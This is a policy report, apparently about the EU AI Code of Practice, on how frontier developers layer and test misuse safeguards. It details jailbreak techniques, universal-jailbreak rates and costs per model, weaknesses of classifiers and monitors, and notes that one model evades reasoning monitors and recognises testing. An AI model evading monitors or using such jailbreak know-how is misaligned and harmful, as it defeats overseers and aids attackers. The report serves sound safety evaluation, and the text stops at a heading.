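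The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level and that it had increased its robustness testing in response.

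Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal governance body decides whether the case is adequate.

All three developers therefore start from capabilities, as the Code does, and then ask whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. None of these frameworks sets a maximum break rate, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" is no more precise than "sufficiently robust".

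The Code is stricter than Anthropic's policy in two respects. It requires measurable tiers, whereas Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic also weighs risks against benefits, while Measure 4.1 requires the risk to be acceptable and does not mention benefits.

The most important difference is that Anthropic can now justify a release partly by comparing its models with those of its competitors, even if it considers the risk from the industry as a whole to be high. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused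 alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Measure 4.2 makes no exception for what competitors do. A provider can argue that its model adds little risk because a freely available one already gives attackers the same help. In the worked example, that would mean a smaller rise in each attacker's chances. But the provider cannot argue that an unacceptable risk becomes acceptable because a rival would otherwise get ahead. This does not show that Anthropic is in breach, since its policy is voluntary and the company says it will address stricter legal requirements in separate documents. However, a signatory could not simply submit such reasoning to the AI Office as proof that it had followed the Code.

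### How much now depends on safeguards

Until recently, a provider could often argue that its model was not capable enough to cause a disaster even if someone removed its safeguards. If that were true in the worked example, the rise in each attacker's chances would be close to zero, and the break rate would hardly matter. Providers of the most advanced models can no longer rely on this argument for cyberattacks.

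The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, AISI reported. The institute then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest represents a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all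 12 of its runs.

Zero Energy is a simulation, and a real company with a good security team might have caught the models. Even so, AISI described the results as a sign of rapid progress in cyber capability since April.

The testers ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what an attacker could gain by breaking the safeguards, but not how hard that would be. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes the same point about public versions of the models, which have the safeguards switched on.

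This matters for the Code because cyber offence is one of the four specified risks. A model that can break into a well-protected network without human help plausibly lowers the barriers for attackers significantly. Its provider can accept this risk only if it can show that few attackers will get past the safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the acceptance decision depends on the safeguards, the more thoroughly they must be tested. Here the decision depends almost entirely on the safeguards, so light testing would not be enough.

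The results also show why the safety margin has to allow for future capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra completed every run, with no gradual rise between them. A provider that had set its margin by assuming a small improvement on the earlier results would have set it much too low. The margin also has to account for progress in defence. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and how quickly they respond will affect how much harm a jailbroken model can do.

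If a provider cannot show that its safeguards are good enough, Measure 4.2 requires it to hold the model back or restrict it. A recent example suggests that holding models back is commercially possible. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic chose to do this, but a provider following the Code might have to.

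### Providers set their own criteria

Critics can fairly object that the company with the most to gain from a release decides how much risk is acceptable. In the worked example, a provider that accepted 0.1 disasters a year instead of 0.01 could tolerate a break rate of 5%, ten times higher, with the same twofold margin. Its safeguards would then be easier to approve even though they hadn't improved.

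Providers can also change their criteria later. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's February 2026 revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic and prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep in practice. Both may be right, but neither view offers much reassurance about voluntary limits. Six months after the revision, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good technical reasons for such changes, but outsiders will still find it hard to tell whether it moved a threshold because the old one was wrong or because a model was about to cross it.

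The Code makes it harder for a provider to change its criteria unnoticed. The provider must justify the criteria in its Framework, complete the Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If it updates the Framework, it must record what it changed and why. It must also justify the release in the Model Report. A provider could still relax a criterion after seeing its test results, but the AI Office would be able to see the change.

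Defenders of this arrangement can also point out that fixed numbers would quickly become outdated. If the drafters had tied the cyber offence rules to The Last Ones in April 2026, the test would have been too easy by December to separate the leading models. A requirement that models resist human attackers for a set number of hours could become just as outdated once automated systems find jailbreaks faster than people do.

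This is a good argument against writing particular tests into the Code, but a weak one against setting a limit on risk. A maximum of 0.01 expected disasters a year would not become outdated when models improved. Aircraft and nuclear regulators use such targets, although they have decades of data on failures and the AI Office has almost none. A common limit would at least stop each provider from choosing its own and make disagreements about the other inputs easier to see.

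Some providers want outsiders to have a larger role. Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing. He accepts that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but believes the right choices can make them very small. The Code does not define "very small", so the AI Office has to judge each provider's limit by the reasons the provider gives for it.

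## Choosing safeguards for a model the provider hosts

A provider that hosts its own model controls every step between the user's request and the answer, so it can put several safeguards in a row, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Measure 5.1 of the Code gives examples of safety mitigations but doesn't require any particular one. The table lists the usual layers in the order a request reaches them and matches each to the closest example.

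| Layer | What it acts on | Closest example in Measure 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and vetted access | The user | Staging access, for instance by limiting it to vetted users |
| Input screening | The request | Monitoring and filtering inputs |
| Refusal training | The model's behaviour | Fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests |
| Monitoring of reasoning and internal signals | The model's processing | Emerging mitigations, such as transparency into a model's reasoning |
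| Output screening | The answer | Monitoring and filtering outputs |
| Account bans and patches | Patterns across many conversations | No direct match; expanding access on the basis of monitoring after release comes nearest |

### Account checks and vetted access

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. OpenAI also varies access by user. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a plan to limit advanced cybersecurity work with GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers at first. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

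Vetting can distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones when no filter could do so from the text alone. For example, security testers and criminals both write code that exploits software flaws, and Anthropic points out that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Vetting fails if an approved user is dishonest or someone steals an approved account.

Providers may also know too little about their users to enforce a rule on access. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

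### Input screening

An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model answers. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish four kinds of use:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water system, which they should always block.
- High-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as penetration testing. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to limit them to trustworthy users.
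- Lower-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these but still block a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, which they should allow.

Anthropic sets its detector's boundary so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. This blocks some harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The Code uses that term differently, for the allowance in a provider's risk assessment. The strict boundary catches more of the dangerous requests that look almost innocent. It also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless.

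Input screening fails when an attacker disguises a request well enough or spreads a project over several conversations that each look ordinary. OpenAI responded to the second problem by monitoring high-risk users with more context from across their conversations.

### Refusal training

Refusal training stops most plainly worded harmful requests and adds no step when the model runs. It can also improve a great deal from one model to the next. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

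However, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and the model tends to refuse similar requests in similar ways. Even so, when a model's refusal rate is above 90%, other layers still have to stop many attacks.

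Refusal training falls short partly because it generalises imperfectly. Developers can train a model on only a sample of harmful requests, and attackers look for forms that the sample missed. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note that encoding a request or turning it into an image may put it in a form on which the model has had less safety training.

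A model that relies on its own refusals has to both interpret a request and decide whether to refuse it. Developers train models to follow long instructions, play roles and complete unfinished documents because customers want these abilities, and jailbreaks exploit them to get around refusals. A separate classifier only has to label the text without following the instructions in it, so the same tricks are less likely to work on it.

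Refusals can also weaken unintentionally between versions. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused them all. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused 100%.

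The versions with full production safeguards refused every request, because the classifiers blocked what the model itself would have answered. That is good evidence for having a second layer of safeguards, although the benchmark doesn't measure how well they hold against a skilled attacker. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, since an attacker might get past the classifiers and a provider might switch them off for trusted users.

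OpenAI disclosed a related problem in the system card for GPT-6.2, which reports the company's safety tests. The company said that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and that it had responded by adjusting what they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the problem only partly fixed. A provider therefore can't assume that a new version is as robust as the last one, even if the training methods have improved.

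### Monitoring of reasoning and internal signals

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this text and stop the model if the reasoning turns to something dangerous. Other detectors read the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. Because the model computes these anyway, a simple detector needs little extra computation. It may also catch a disguised request that a text filter misses, because the model has to work out what a request is about to answer it usefully.

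OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber misuse with GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop the task if they find any. The monitors are relevant to the risk of loss of control because they target the model's behaviour rather than the user's.

Reasoning monitors work only while the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. GPT-6.2 Astra evades them better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests, and it shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that current monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

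### Output screening

An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. It can catch a disguised request that got past every earlier safeguard, because the attacker still needs the dangerous information in a usable form.

The classifier may miss an answer that is disguised, or one that looks harmless when read without the request. It also has to judge unfinished answers, because chatbot users expect to see text immediately, so a dangerous detail may appear before the classifier reacts. The provider can hold the text back for longer, but then every user has to wait.

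### Account bans and patches

Some attacks can be detected only across many conversations. In February 2026, researchers at AISI described the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack is hard to stop within a single conversation, but it sets off many alarms while it searches for a jailbreak. The researchers therefore recommended monitoring requests in bulk.

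A ban can end a user's search for a jailbreak. It does little against someone who opens new accounts, or who gets a finished jailbreak from somebody else and may succeed on the first attempt. The provider needs patches for finished jailbreaks.

Fable 5 needed a new safeguard within days of its release on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to the export controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is evidence of a fast response but weak evidence of how well the classifier will block the next attack.

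Anthropic considered the bypass minor, because weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. People outside the company sometimes disagree with it about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported in June that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

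To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
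- how easily an attacker could find it.

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum, which the assessors can raise but not lower.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Existing tools include other AI models, so as those models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even though attackers have become more capable. If several developers have equally weak safeguards, each can argue that its own jailbreaks add little because attackers could use the others' models.

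### What the layers achieve together

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, are a useful starting point because the company reported both their benefits and their drawbacks. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which content on dangerous weapons the model may and may not provide. It used a language model to generate training examples from these rules, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.

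Anthropic tested the system with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The company also invited people to attack the classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 participants found no universal jailbreak for an early prototype, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version for a week in February 2025. Four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

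In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. A detector that needs little computation checks the model's activations in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The stronger classifier reads the request and the answer together, which helps it catch harmful answers that look harmless on their own. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a strong classifier on every conversation. About 1,700 hours of attacks revealed one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

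Anthropic again accepted more false alarms with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because it is a share of sessions and includes justified blocks. The safeguards now also have to cover cybersecurity, which overlaps with everyday programming much more than weapons research does.

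Later results for the same model family were better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June patch. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

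A second layer adds more protection when it fails on different requests from the first. Suppose a model's refusals let through 8.5% of jailbreak attempts and its classifiers let through 4.4%. These figures, for GPT-6 Astra and the 2025 classifiers, come from different tests and are only illustrative. If the two layers failed independently, 0.37% of attempts would get past both. If every attempt that got past the classifiers also got past the refusals, 4.4% would get past both, and the refusals would add no protection.

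Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, along with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals, so that one layer can catch what another misses. But two classifiers trained on the same examples may well have the same blind spots, so testing each layer separately doesn't show how often an attack would get past all of them. To justify claiming a low break rate, a provider would have to test the complete set of safeguards and record which layer stopped each attack.

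### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts take to defeat them. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the time needed to find them was increasing quickly for some systems. To defeat the safeguards against biological misuse, the experts needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, around 40 times as long.

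Results from 2026 also suggest that safeguards delay experts rather than stop them. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in April, its experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

Fable 5 may be harder to break. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, and FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its July comparison. But FAR.AI didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are among the most powerful. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

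Seven hours of an expert's time could mean very different levels of protection, depending on the attacker. Most people who might misuse a model are much less skilled than AISI's testers and would need far longer, if they succeeded at all. But someone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon could probably find the time or use someone else's jailbreak. The figure also depends on whether the testers can be banned. If the provider exempts them, the test leaves out a safeguard that real attackers would face, and the protection may be stronger than the result suggests.

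The trend is encouraging for compliance with the Code, but the absolute figures are not. A provider that relies on a seven-hour delay has to explain why attackers who could cause large-scale harm would give up or be caught within that time.

### Staged access, weaker models and their costs

Limiting access can protect a model whose other safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software with it. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the public.

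Staging access gives a head start only to the defenders the provider selects. Other companies, including small software firms that may need the help most, have to protect themselves with weaker tools. European organisations may also have to wait for decisions made in the United States. When Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 in late June, it started with a set of US organisations that the US government had approved, while international partners had to wait.

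When a classifier detects a risky request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system sends it to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of refusing. Users still get an answer, which makes a cautious classifier easier to tolerate, and an attacker whose request is rerouted can get help only from the weaker model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for users outside biology by weeks or months. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research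 and drug development.

Safeguards can also make a model less useful to programmers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Because Anthropic published both scores, customers could see how much the safeguards reduced performance.

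paddo also points out a security problem. In Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker model. Sending a request there may reduce the harm an attacker can do, but it may also make an attack more likely to succeed. The provider has to show that the risk from the weaker model is acceptable too, and to check this again whenever it replaces that model with a better one.

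Measure 5.1 sets no limit on how many legitimate requests a safeguard may block, so a provider can meet it with a very crude filter, as long as the filter is robust. But false alarms give customers a reason to switch to a competitor, which puts commercial pressure on the provider to reduce them. The AI Office should closely examine later updates as well as the launch safeguards, because a provider that reduces false alarms may also let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it checked that its updated biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but that description doesn't give a break rate.

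### Much less protection against manipulation

The strongest safeguards cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues observe that developers have put the most effort into these two areas, and infer that if safeguards are weak there, they are probably weak elsewhere. Harmful manipulation is also one of the Code's four specified risks, but providers have published much less evidence of safeguards against it.

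Fable 5's cyber classifiers cover fraud, scams and social engineering only when they involve malware or another cyber element. Anthropic says separate classifiers block some activities outside that scope, but it doesn't say which. Fraud against individuals is not necessarily manipulation in the Code's sense, but the same persuasive abilities can serve both.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. It has no category for manipulation, so even exceptional skill at influencing voters would not trigger its safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework does include a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic tests its models for this kind of misuse, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the Fable 5.2 system card, has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

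Classifiers are less developed for manipulation because a message from a manipulation campaign can look like an ordinary political advertisement, whereas instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are recognisable as such. The harm often comes from who sends the message, how many people receive it and whether they know who is behind it. A filter that blocked every persuasive political text would stop a great deal of legitimate speech and still miss campaigns built from innocuous messages.

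Account monitoring suits this risk better because it can detect one customer producing thousands of messages under different names. However, it does not cover what happens to the messages after they leave the provider's system, and the people running a campaign can spread the work over many accounts or several providers.

A provider could still meet Measure 5.1 with few safeguards against manipulation if it showed that its model added little to what campaigners can already do. It would need to measure the added effect, as it does for biology and hacking. If it found a serious risk, the refusal and break rates from its weapons and cyber tests would not show that its safeguards against manipulation were robust.

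## Testing safeguards under attack

Article 55 requires adversarial testing but leaves the method to the provider. Appendix 3 of the Code fills much of that gap. Samwald and colleagues arranged its requirements by topic, but a provider could work through them in this order:

1. Test a helpful-only version of the model, which has few or no safety mitigations, to see what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards.
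2. Switch on the safeguards and attack the version that customers will use.
3. Give the testers at least the skills and tools of the likely attackers.
4. Bring in independent outside evaluators.
5. Allow enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example.
6. Record how testers got past the safeguards, and judge how likely the results are to change.

### Turning Appendix 3 into a test plan

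A provider needs to test the model both with and without its safeguards because the release decision depends on both results. In the biological weapons example, the helpful-only test would help estimate how much the model raises each attacker's chances of causing a disaster, and attacking the finished product would help estimate the break rate. Measuring capabilities only on the finished product would probably underestimate them, because a model that refuses the test questions looks less capable than it is. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the scores.

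Appendix 3.3 names fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, so a provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model should also test its fine-tuning service against attack.

Under Appendix 3.2, testers must at least match the people who might misuse the model in their skill at elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. The provider therefore has to decide who those people are before it chooses its testers. If its risk scenario is a trained biologist helped by an experienced jailbreaker, a test by general software engineers would not be enough. Even if the provider assumes that its attackers are amateurs, it can't use weak attacks, because Appendix 3.3 separately requires at least state-of-the-art techniques for testing safeguards.

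Outside evaluators must also run tests, with two exceptions. One applies if the provider looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, for example in its safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk. This exception could let a weakened safeguard through, because capability scores are a poor guide to robustness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that capability benchmarks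 explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models. The second condition covers only differences the provider has noticed. SecureBio discovered by testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it had almost stopped refusing one kind of biological request, which a comparison of capability scores would have missed.

Under the Code, twenty business days is an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Testers need that time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations as well as to attack the safeguards. A provider could justify a shorter period for a familiar test, but a new method may need longer.

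Appendix 3.1 requires results that are valid inside and outside the test and that others can reproduce. This is difficult because safeguards can treat the same request differently at different times. FAR.AI sent plain harmful requests to four models, repeating each request ten times, and the providers' filters sometimes blocked a request on one run but not on the next. A useful test record therefore includes the exact model version, which safeguards were running, how many attempts the testers made, which layer stopped each blocked attempt, and whether the provider could have banned the testers.

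Testing continues after release under Measure 3.5, which requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These terms matter because a provider has little incentive to support a study that ranks its safeguards last.

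### Four models and the same 1,500 attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a kind of comparison that providers rarely make. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

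The researchers tested all 1,500 jailbreaks against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on eight harmful requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on another 24 requests, again dropping any that worked on fewer than half, and then tested the rest on the full set of 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

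| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's jailbreaks, which the expert hadn't tuned to either model, were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence for the Code's rule about matching attackers' skill. A provider that tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only with random combinations would have found a failure rate below 2%, while an experienced person could succeed almost half the time.

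Google and the developer of Grok, which signed as xAI, have both signed the Safety and Security chapter, yet both had weak results, so their signatures did not indicate how robust these models were. The results don't prove a breach, because the researchers measured whether the models gave specific, relevant help but not whether that help was correct or how much it would add to an attacker's abilities. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the study was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair point, and a provider could use it in its risk estimate. But the provider would need evidence that all 231 jailbreaks were minor, even though outside experts had reviewed half of the test requests to make sure they were plainly useful for causing harm.

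The strong models reached the same result in different ways. When the researchers sent requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's filters blocked all of them before Fable 5 generated an answer. OpenAI's filters blocked most biological and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but hardly any chemical ones, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the rest. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 180 more technical requests, also without a jailbreak.

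### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 figure is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It covers only the cost of using the model and applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker starting from nothing would have to spend time building similar tools, but could save money by copying someone else's jailbreak.

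The researchers also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, correcting for near-duplicates. On that estimate, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581, excluding biology. The models stay in the same order, but the order of the domains changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain at $24, while the more careful estimate makes it the most expensive of the four that random search broke. The figures are good enough for comparing providers, but not for deciding which domain a provider most needs to work on.

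The technical report doesn't support the launch statement's claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain". For biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, and the expert found none on Grok 4.5.

Even the biology results need some caution, because the researchers used automated judges to score the answers. These judges are language models that classify whether each response gives real help. To check them, people labelled 600 responses. The judges wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses, but they missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology.

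A jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% if the judges missed a third of its successes, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In practice the errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and the same process found ten universal biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence that none exists than the same result in cyber, where the judges missed only 11% of successes. A provider that uses automated judges should measure their errors separately for each domain before reporting that it found no universal jailbreaks.

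### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its set of attacks into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Two developers' models already resisted all the attacks in the study. The researchers conclude that better engineering could have protected a model that fails, using methods that competitors have described publicly.

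The Standard has no legal force, but it could be useful to the AI Office. A provider whose model fails under attacks that competitors' models withstand would struggle to claim that its safeguards are best practice under the Code. It could still argue that its remaining risk is acceptable, for example because its model contains little information about weapons.

Passing the Minimal Standard is much less informative, because it leaves out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and use its responses to improve the next attempt. Running such a search for every combination of attack, model and request would have cost too much. But adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that AISI researchers described in February 2026 is adaptive. Since Appendix 3.3 requires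 state-of-the-art techniques, a provider can't satisfy it by running the Minimal Standard alone, at least if its release decision depends heavily on its safeguards.

Results from Cisco, which sells security products, suggest that a test can miss a lot if it stops after one message. Against Claude Opus 4.5, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time and attacks over several turns 11.16%. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Three Amazon models, however, resisted attacks over several turns better than single-message attacks. Turning on one Grok model's reasoning mode, with everything else the same, cut the success rate over several turns by almost 45 percentage points. The provider therefore has to test every configuration it sells, including the cheaper ones that reason less.

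Tests that use only plain harmful requests are even worse. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) found that this Chinese model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the same short piece of text was added to each one. A provider could truthfully report the 0.3% in its documentation, but the AI Office could not learn from that figure how the model responds to adversarial pressure.

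Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of 54 models, including more recent closed ones. For help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates show that some attacks still get through the newest safeguards, but they aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, which count jailbreaks that work across a whole domain. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 against Gemini 4 Neon.

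### What zero failures prove

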